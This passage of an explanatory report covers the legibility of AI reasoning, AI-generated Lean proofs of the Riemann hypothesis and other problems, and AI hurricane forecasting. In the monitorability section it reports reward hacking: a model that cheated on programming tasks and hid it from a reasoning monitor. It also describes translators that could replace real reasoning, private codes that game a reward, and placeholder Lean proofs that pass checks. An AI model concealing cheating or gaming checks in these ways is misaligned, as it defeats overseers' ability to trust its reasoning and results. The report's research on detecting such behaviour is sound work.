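where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ gives the probability that a person would write a particular chain of thought and answer to question $x$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. They prove that for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward. A model earns the most reward by always giving the likeliest answer, whereas people vary, so the model has to move ever further from human writing.

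The proof does not establish how much reward a model loses under a given cap, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it. The definition also counts anything unusual as drift, even if it is easy to read. Suppose one person in a hundred would solve a puzzle with a short, clear argument, and a model writes that argument every time. By the definition, the model has drifted a long way, but the other 99 people could read the argument easily. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model gave the usual wrong reasoning followed by the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. That is true, but the model could give the rare correct reasoning instead.

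Their practical evidence is more persuasive. They cite DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero, a model trained through rewards alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but the model less accurate. They also cite Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably harmed their performance. So passages that look like nonsense to people can still help the model perform well.

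Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. They trained a solver only to get the answer right, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. On a set of maths problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translator 56.9, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues had used. Part of that gap may be because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

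The translator is "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's, so it could replace the solver's actual reasoning with a neater argument for the same result. That would be a serious problem for someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating or has been swayed by a hint. It would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a sum is right, and in mathematics a translator could even write a formal proof for a program to check.

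For those readers, the best evidence against an unavoidable cost comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model then does:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big]$$

The model makes $n$ attempts at a question $x$. Attempt $i$ produces reasoning $z_i$ and an output $o_i$ of length $|o_i|$. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than it is, on average, after the reasoning from the $n$ attempts. A further constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

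In one test, Anwar and colleagues first trained a model to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On a set of difficult science questions, the new stage recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. It recovered less on two other sets of questions, but the model's performance stayed the same or improved.

In another experiment, they started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the new training, the model's reasoning was more revealing and its work was better. The program caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, and the share of tasks the model solved honestly rose from 11.2 to 48.6 percent.

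Kim and Lee's result suggests that the 20-point loss in performance from making answers checkable comes from one training method, at least for school maths. The case for readable reasoning is less settled. In the brevity test, an AI judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4, and shortening it lowered the score only from 3.79 to 3.48. Recovering part of that small drop is much easier than making reasoning like "But forging above" readable.

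## Machine-made proofs and the mathematicians who must understand them

Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had to read the school-maths solutions they judged. Mathematicians can now tell whether a proof is right without reading it, if it is in a language that a computer can check. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems with such proofs, and mathematicians knew the results were right before anyone could fully explain why.

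### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a programming language for writing proofs with a program that checks them. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software. A user states the theorem in code, then supplies the steps of the proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

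Take the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number. The author has to define "even", for instance by saying that $a$ is even if some whole number $k$ satisfies $a = k + k$. Given a second even number $b = m + m$, the proof offers $k + m$ as the number whose double is $a + b$:

$$a+b=(k+k)+(m+m)=(k+m)+(k+m)$$

The kernel checks that each rearrangement uses an accepted law of addition, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether they understood it.

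But the kernel does not check whether a definition means what its author intended. If the author mistakenly let $k$ be a fraction, 3 would count as even, because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5, and the theorem would still pass. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had done much of this work before there was a proof to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

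A file can also pass the check without proving the result in its title. Park describes two attempts to translate an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős into Lean. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In one attempt, an automated system filled a gap in the library with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. In the other, the team wrote the two deepest results into the theorem as unproved assumptions. This was more transparent, because anyone who read the theorem's statement could see the assumptions.

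Using one program to check another's work is less circular than it may sound, because Lean's kernel applies fixed logical rules and doesn't guess as a language model does. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

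A checked proof may still teach nobody anything, because the kernel requires every step and treats them all alike, without showing a reader which ones matter. Mathematicians usually learn that from their failed attempts and write with it in mind. The Fields medalist Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a proof's "penumbra". Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports his view that a machine's proof can be correct and lack it.

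### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* explains a family of logic problems with the example of a host whose guests will come only on certain conditions. The problem is to find out whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Ten names allow more than 1,000 lists, and 266 names allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three guests, as in "Ana comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes".

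A clever program can rule out many lists without trying them. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much work this could save. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed number $\delta$ greater than zero, no program can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ guests in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. If so, every $1/\delta$ extra guests would on average double the work in the hardest cases, whatever the program.

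AI proved this false. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found a faster method on 16 October 2026 and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. With the new method, the larger the party, the more extra guests it takes to double the work. The work still grows too fast to settle P versus NP, which asks whether problems like this have truly fast solutions.

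According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean file proves a slightly weaker bound on running time than OpenAI's paper does. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, but anyone who wants to use the stronger one has to rely on the paper's written argument.

Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis had already been shown to be false, but the simpler proofs matter because hundreds of studies had used it to argue that other problems are hard, typically by showing that a fast method for the other problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT. Now that 3-SAT has a faster method, those arguments no longer show that the other problems are hard, though they may still be. Researchers have to reconsider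 each problem, and a proof they can follow helps them see whether the same idea applies to it.

Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to make the discovery. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that people who solve a problem also share how they reached the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise an independent review but wrote that their involvement was not a certification. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference.

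### Five experts and 1,147 pages

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments very closely. But mathematicians had been unable to show that the quantum version of the theory is well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Physicists often calculate with approximations, for example by replacing continuous space with a fine grid. To prove that the theory exists, someone has to show that these approximations approach a well-defined mathematical object.

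This is half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and it remains open.

An OpenAI model wrote a proof of existence in September 2026, and OpenAI finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. The company announced the result ten days later and gave the proof to a committee of five instead of publishing it. According to Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), the committee was led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, and its other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

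The committee accepted the proof on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written version, which is 1,147 pages long and would have taken about 76 pages a day to read in that time. They relied on Lean to check the logic and on their own expertise to judge what the statement meant. This was a sensible division of labour, but it left the proof unexplained.

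In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly acknowledged the human work on which the proof rests. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

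One critic disputes the committee's reading of the problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, points out that the official text excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes enough properties of the resulting theory. A weak-existence argument shows that some of the approximations must converge, but reveals little about the limit. The critic says OpenAI proved only this. Jaffe wrote the official text with Witten and sat on the committee that accepted the proof, which is a good reason to trust the committee's reading over the critic's. Lean can't settle the matter, because everyone accepts that the theorem in the file is proved and the disagreement is about whether it is the theorem the institute asked for.

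The committee's decision to keep the written proof private was harder to defend. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the same site, reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI called for the proof's immediate release. Within hours of the Lean code becoming public, other groups started using AI to explain it. The committee released the manuscript in late November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* then objected that OpenAI had also announced a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics, although the theory in the manuscript had no Higgs field. Physicists outside the committee could not check OpenAI's description for a month.

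### How far understanding has followed the Riemann proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the significant zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on a single line. His hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be:

$$\lvert \pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)\rvert \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, and $C$ is a constant. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

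On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he found with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it after confirming that it proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge was open about how little of the proof he could explain, warning in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

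Other people began shortening and explaining the proof at once.

| Date (2026) | Text | Length | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Lean proof by Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines | Nearly everything, for a human reader |
| 22 November | Guide by Michael Rubinstein, second version | 265 pages | 13 assumptions behind a central step |
| 25 November | Shorter Lean proofs by Luke Sernau, colleagues and Claude | 76,000 lines, or about 300,000 in a more readable version | The ideas, in ordinary mathematical prose |
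| 2 December | Note by Olga Holtz | 6 pages | Why the main inequality holds |

The 76,000-line proof was less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, and Andrew Sutherland, at MIT, rechecked it and found no errors. Alpöge had already said that his code was full of "garbage", so much of the original's length was probably waste. But as Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) points out, shorter code isn't necessarily easier for a person to understand.

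A note by Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, shows how much of the proof can be explained in six pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note's central idea, the "fourth-power criterion". Holtz constructs a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Each sample at $j^4$ has weight $4j^3$, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples approximate a continuous average. Holtz proves that if the total up to $T$ grows no faster than about $T^2$, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero off Riemann's line would cause swings large enough to exceed that limit.

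The note does not prove the hardest part, that the total stays within the limit. Holtz refers readers to the Lean proof for that. The Lean proof uses a long chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The chain's length, which Claude supplied along with other steps, grows in proportion to the square root of the primes involved. A reader of the note can therefore understand why the inequality is enough, but has to rely on Lean's check that the inequality holds.

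Rubinstein has since described the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its main ideas, the construction of objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. These constraints are useful because together they can force a value to be zero, as with a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000. Two other projects have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent person has fully reviewed them.

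Two weeks after the announcement, specialists had an outline and some of the ideas, but no complete explanation that people had checked. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had also posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo tries to prove a more general result without AI. Experts can read its argument, but it still has gaps, so they do not know whether it works.

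### Whether a checked answer is enough

In September 2026, twenty-eight Fields medallists issued a joint statement (news.at, *Mathematik und KI*), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, warning that using open problems as a benchmark for AI can put solutions ahead of human understanding (Avila et al., 2026). After OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts in October, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a science "that centers human understanding" (quoted in Zhu et al.). Both groups are defending an old view of the subject. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

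The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of why mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation, because almost nobody doubted it. They already had many theorems that assumed it was true, and they hoped a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Fields medallist James Maynard told *The New York Times*. Tao said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the machine-made proof. He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren.

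Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds the longer-term worry that people may have fewer good questions to ask if machines settle the old problems first. Mathematicians think of new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and the struggle also teaches them which techniques are promising.

Those who think a checked result is already useful can point to how quickly people used this one. In November, *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) derived a new result from a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. Pintz had earlier proved a limit on how many zeros with real part above 9/10 a large class of functions can have. The newly proved result extends that limit down to 3/4. The argument requires only that the hypothesis be true, as does every older theorem that assumed it.

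A checked proof also makes it safer to look for a better one. Sernau's team could delete more than 99 percent of the code and have Lean confirm that the rest still worked. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge's decision to publish, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared the result to finding the right book in a library of every possible book, and said Alpöge had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense.

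AI can help with that work. Holtz wrote the six-page note with help from ChatGPT. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, no longer reads AI-written papers directly. He first asks a machine to explain the new ideas, then tries to fill in the details. Tao used a chatbot in a similar way to study another of Claude's results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

The best evidence that explanation can come later is another October result, OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper was 49 pages long, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written, but within weeks he had reduced the argument to half a page. However, that proof contained many familiar ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest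 challenge* that the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance, so it may take much longer to digest.

The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. A proof can supply the true statement Pintz needed long before it supplies the reason Maynard wanted. The case for leaving explanation to AI is weaker, because Lean checks the formal proof but not the prose explaining it. Kerr's habit of filling in the details is a reasonable safeguard. Nobody has yet given mathematicians the kind of test Michie proposed, to see whether studying an AI's explanation lets them solve problems they could not solve before.

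Work left for later may also never get done. Calegari recalls the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians announced it in the 1980s but took about two more decades to complete it. Interest in the field then declined, even though rich questions remained.

### Who does the explaining

OpenAI's October release lists 721 manuscripts, and Lean has checked the main result in about 42 percent of them. The other 420 or so may contain errors, and the company withdrew three the next day. Human referees still have to look for mistakes in the unchecked papers. In the checked papers, they can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the result matters and whether anyone can follow the argument.

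In a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari proposes that journals treat every paper as if its authors had used AI. Authors would have to explain why their result is interesting and how it fits into the field, and journals would give more weight to ideas and exposition. If editors can't make the change, he would consider abandoning journals for a time. Universities would hire based more on conversation, technical skill and breadth than on lists of publications.

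These changes would address an incentive problem. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the mathematician David Bessis asks what reason anyone has to "sort out the mess" after a solution has gone viral. Explaining someone else's solution is slow and brings little of the fame that comes from announcing one. OpenAI's own panel of mathematical advisers recommended paying experts to analyse AI results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel also wanted companies to post results in open repositories, with Lean proofs and an account of how they chose the problems. It advised against giving selected people early access, as happened with the Yang–Mills committee, because that makes access unequal, lets a company benefit from their reputations and may bias the selection.

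Assigning credit also takes expert reading, because Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not who thought of it first. There is at least one other case besides Balaban's. Scientific American found that the key step in another OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company's first announcement did not appear to acknowledge. The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the rules predate AI.

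Some of the most useful work restates a machine's result in terms other researchers already know. In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous record of just over 5/12. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) then gave a new proof of the same bound, based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. The Riemann proof soon superseded this bound, but Ye's version connects it to methods number theorists can study and reuse. Ye also asks whether someone could have combined those papers 26 years before Claude, and the new proof suggests that they could.

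## AI weather models inside hurricane forecasting

People have to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane arrives, so they cannot verify a forecast first, the way mathematicians can check a machine-made proof with the proof checker Lean. In June 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models whose reasoning its forecasters could not follow, so they had to judge the models by their track record. One of these models, from Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms more accurately than NHC's official forecasts at every lead time up to four days.

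### Two ways to predict a storm

A physics-based forecast starts from an "analysis", a weather agency's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which it builds from observations and a physics model. A supercomputer then spends hours solving equations for how wind, heat and moisture will move. Global models are good at predicting the large air currents that steer a storm, but their grids are too coarse to capture the processes near its core that help determine its strength. Regional models use finer grids and predict strength better, but they predict the path less accurately.

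DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, also starts from an analysis, but it has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model predicts the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the process from that prediction, out to 15 days. Each forecast takes just under a minute on one specialised chip. Random variation inside the network makes every run slightly different, so a set of 50 or more runs, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the outcome is.

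Google DeepMind's model trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes. The cyclone records were important because the global data describe the weather in squares about 28 kilometres wide, which smooths away a hurricane's strongest winds. AI models that learned from such data alone predicted storms that were too weak. DeepMind's model also learned to reproduce the recorded position, wind speed and size of real storms. How it predicts strength so accurately from such coarse data is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

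### How the National Hurricane Center makes a forecast

Every six hours, NHC predicts each storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. Forecasters have three hours to do this, and many physics models finish too late, so NHC usually shifts a model's previous run to match where the storm is now. DeepMind's forecasts need the same adjustment. The model runs in a minute, but it can't start until an analysis of the atmosphere is ready, so its output arrives about six and a half hours after the time that analysis describes.

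Forecasters compare the individual models with "consensus aids", which are averages of several models. Some, such as HCCA, give more weight to models that have done well and correct for the models' known biases. The forecaster then decides on the official forecast and publishes a discussion of the reasons for it. According to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), many of that year's discussions referred to the DeepMind model.

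After the season, NHC compares its forecasts with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. A track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Because some storms are harder to predict than others, NHC also calculates skill:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's average error and $e_b$ is the average error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms typically behaved. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official two-day track forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and the baseline by 190.6, for a skill of 72 percent.

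NHC publishes these results even when they are unflattering. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that NHC missed both of its two-day Atlantic targets, narrowly for track (an error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52) and by a wider margin for wind speed (13.7 knots against 10). Anyone can also download NHC's individual forecast errors back to 1970 from its *Forecast Verification* page.

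### What one better model does to an average

Suppose three physics models place a storm 60, 40 and 20 miles too far north, so that their average is 40 miles off. A better model places it 10 miles too far south. If forecasters add it as an equal fourth member, the average improves to

$$\frac{60+40+20-10}{4}=27.5 \text{ miles too far north.}$$

If they give the new model 75 percent of the weight and the old average 25 percent, they get

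$$0.75\times(-10)+0.25\times 40=2.5 \text{ miles too far north.}$$

The weighted average is now more accurate than any of the four models, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the new model had been 10 miles too far north instead, the average would have been 17.5 miles off, which is still better than the old average but worse than the new model alone. A new model is therefore most useful if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the others.

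Alet and colleagues found that the errors of DeepMind's model were often less correlated with those of the physics models than the physics models' errors were with one another. They used storms from 2022 to find the best weights for combining the model with NHC's existing consensus aids. It received 75 percent of the weight for latitude and 89 percent for longitude, but only 42 percent for wind speed, where the physics models still had a lot to contribute. On later storms, adding the model made the track consensus 18 to 38 percent more accurate, depending on the lead time, and the wind consensus 5 to 14 percent more accurate.

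### The 2025 scores

The table shows the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report for the 2025 Atlantic season. Within each column, every forecast covers the same cases.

| Forecast | Track, 1 day (nautical miles) | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day (knots) | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
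| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| European global physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| US global physics model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| US regional hurricane model | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

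The DeepMind model's track errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, so Cangialosi and colleagues understate the difference when they say the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast at the shorter lead times. The official track forecast was a little better at five days, though that comparison includes only 59 forecasts. The two were about equal on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, the model's track error at four days was 27 percent smaller than the official one, but the official forecast was better on wind speed at every lead time.

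In 2025, forecasters who had the model's output along with all their other guidance predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many tasks. Because the forecasters could see the model's output, the official forecast does not show what people can do without AI. *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025* (Norcross, 2025) reports that they were "routinely deferring" to the model by the time of Hurricane Melissa in late October. NHC's 2025 track figures contradict Hogsett's statement, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model over multiple storms.

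Melissa was the model's best-known success. A week before the storm reached Jamaica, other models disagreed about its path, but DeepMind's correctly predicted both the path and the storm's Category 5 strength, the highest category. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that NHC's forecasters cited the model as one reason they were confident Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Four days before landfall, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, NHC's parent agency. Hogsett and Google DeepMind both warned against judging a model by one storm, and Hogsett said performance over a whole season matters more.

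### A jumpier but more accurate forecast in 2026

The figures for 2026 are preliminary, since NHC published its 2025 scores the following March. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were up to 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's at five days. DeepMind and the official forecast were again about equal on wind speed, where the HCCA consensus did best. HCCA's good results may be partly due to DeepMind's model, which NHC had added to some of its consensus aids that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

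Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* reports that the Atlantic had only one hurricane all season. It formed in October, after Franklin's figures end.

Forecasters also want successive forecasts to be consistent, which average error doesn't measure. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped around from one run to the next. NHC moved its forecast steadily east, and Franklin thought NHC settled on the right track sooner. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because officials can't easily call off an evacuation and then order it again six hours later. This preference may explain part of the gap in the track scores, although nobody has measured how much.

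### Two models side by side in Europe

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading global physics model, now runs a learned model alongside it. In 2025 the learned model predicted hurricane tracks better than both the physics model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). But it had essentially no skill at predicting hurricane strength. A forecaster who trusted its wind speed predictions because its track predictions were good would have been badly misled.

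In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF's scientists describe a second AI model that adjusts the first one's wind speeds after it has run. In tests on 2025 storms, this cut the error in storm strength to about a third of its previous size, according to Local 10. So far the correction works only on single forecasts, not on the ensembles that forecasters find more useful.

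### Why the forecasters could take it in

Hurricane forecasters did not need to learn a new concept to use DeepMind's model, because it gives a storm's position and wind speed, which they already worked with. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, by contrast, had to work out what its moves had in common. The model's ensembles also translate directly into probabilities. If 200 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the town's estimated risk is 20 percent. In 2026 DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000, which helps with assessing unlikely but disastrous outcomes. Alet and colleagues found that, for people whose precautions cost a thousandth of what they stand to lose, a 1,000-run forecast seven days ahead was more useful than a 50-run forecast five days ahead.

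NHC could also add the model directly to a system it had used for decades. Forecasters find out within five days whether a forecast was right, and a single season gives them well over a hundred cases to score. NHC tested the AI models before using them for decisions, then treated them as one source among many. It added DeepMind's model to some consensus aids only after a full season. Forecasters could still give any particular output less weight or ignore it.

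The scoring was not fully independent of the developers, because Franklin, Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez all co-authored DeepMind's paper. But the errors are public, and outsiders have reached similar conclusions about tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, tested AI models on 178 cyclones. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared in 2025, a DeepMind model gave a higher probability to the places where the storm actually went than ECMWF's physics ensemble did.

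AI models give forecasters less of the reasoning behind a forecast than physics models do. Forecasters are used to seeing how a physics model uses wind, pressure, humidity and sea temperature, and Franklin told KIOS that relying on AI instead can be unsettling. Hogsett says researchers are still working on ways to show forecasters why a model produced a given forecast. Until they succeed, forecasters can cite the DeepMind model as support in a written discussion but can't fully explain why it predicts that a storm will strengthen.

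### Storms outside the record

An AI model that forecasts ordinary storms well may not do as well on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that earlier tests found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones, mostly in models that give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. In their own test, the newer models improved on ECMWF's physics ensemble by more around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, but they still tended to underestimate peak winds. This problem may not affect the wind forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones' separate storm outputs, which it learned from cyclone records, because the team took wind speeds from the general weather maps instead.

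Melissa does not settle the question either. Its winds reached 185 miles per hour, but Norcross gives an estimated 195 for Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in 2013. The model's training data covered storms from around the world, so it probably included at least one stronger than Melissa.

### Whether the predicted weather makes physical sense

In the published *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, one referee raised a more technical objection. During training, the model is scored on each weather variable at each location separately. The referee worried that it could get each value about right while combining them in ways that real weather never does. The referee also pointed out that, unlike a real hurricane, the predicted storm does not affect the predicted atmosphere around it. DeepMind's software has to correct some impossible results afterwards,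 such as an area of the strongest winds that extends beyond the area of weaker ones.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested one such combination: in real cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger winds. The AI models reproduced this relationship well once the researchers allowed for the models' winds being too weak overall. That answers part of the objection, and the referee was mostly satisfied with the revised paper. Forecasters may still depend on other relationships that nobody has tested.

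### What the model still needs from people

DeepMind's model can't replace the physics-based system, because it learned from analyses that physics models helped to produce and needs a new analysis to start each forecast. It also needs current observations. NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to the extra data available then, such as measurements from aircraft that fly into the storm. Alet and colleagues accept that future models will need to work directly from raw observations. Those models would still need the satellites and aircraft, so the success of AI forecasts is a poor reason to cut spending on either. If agencies also let their physics models lapse, the remaining AI models might make similar mistakes, and forecasters could learn less from their agreement.

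Forecasters' own skills may be harder to preserve. If they routinely defer to a model that is usually right, they get less practice at noticing when it is wrong, the paradox of automation that King describes. Dan Brown, who heads NHC's operations, told The Straits Times that the specialist "becomes more important than ever" because the model does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. There is some evidence that this expertise helps. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts predicted rapid strengthening in Atlantic storms better than the models NHC compared them with, though DeepMind's model was available for only the last season.

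NHC's published scores can't show whether its forecasters are losing this skill, because the official forecast now draws on the AI. NHC could find out by asking some forecasters to record one forecast before they see the AI's output and another afterward, then scoring both.

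## Doctrine for commanders who cannot follow the machine's reasoning

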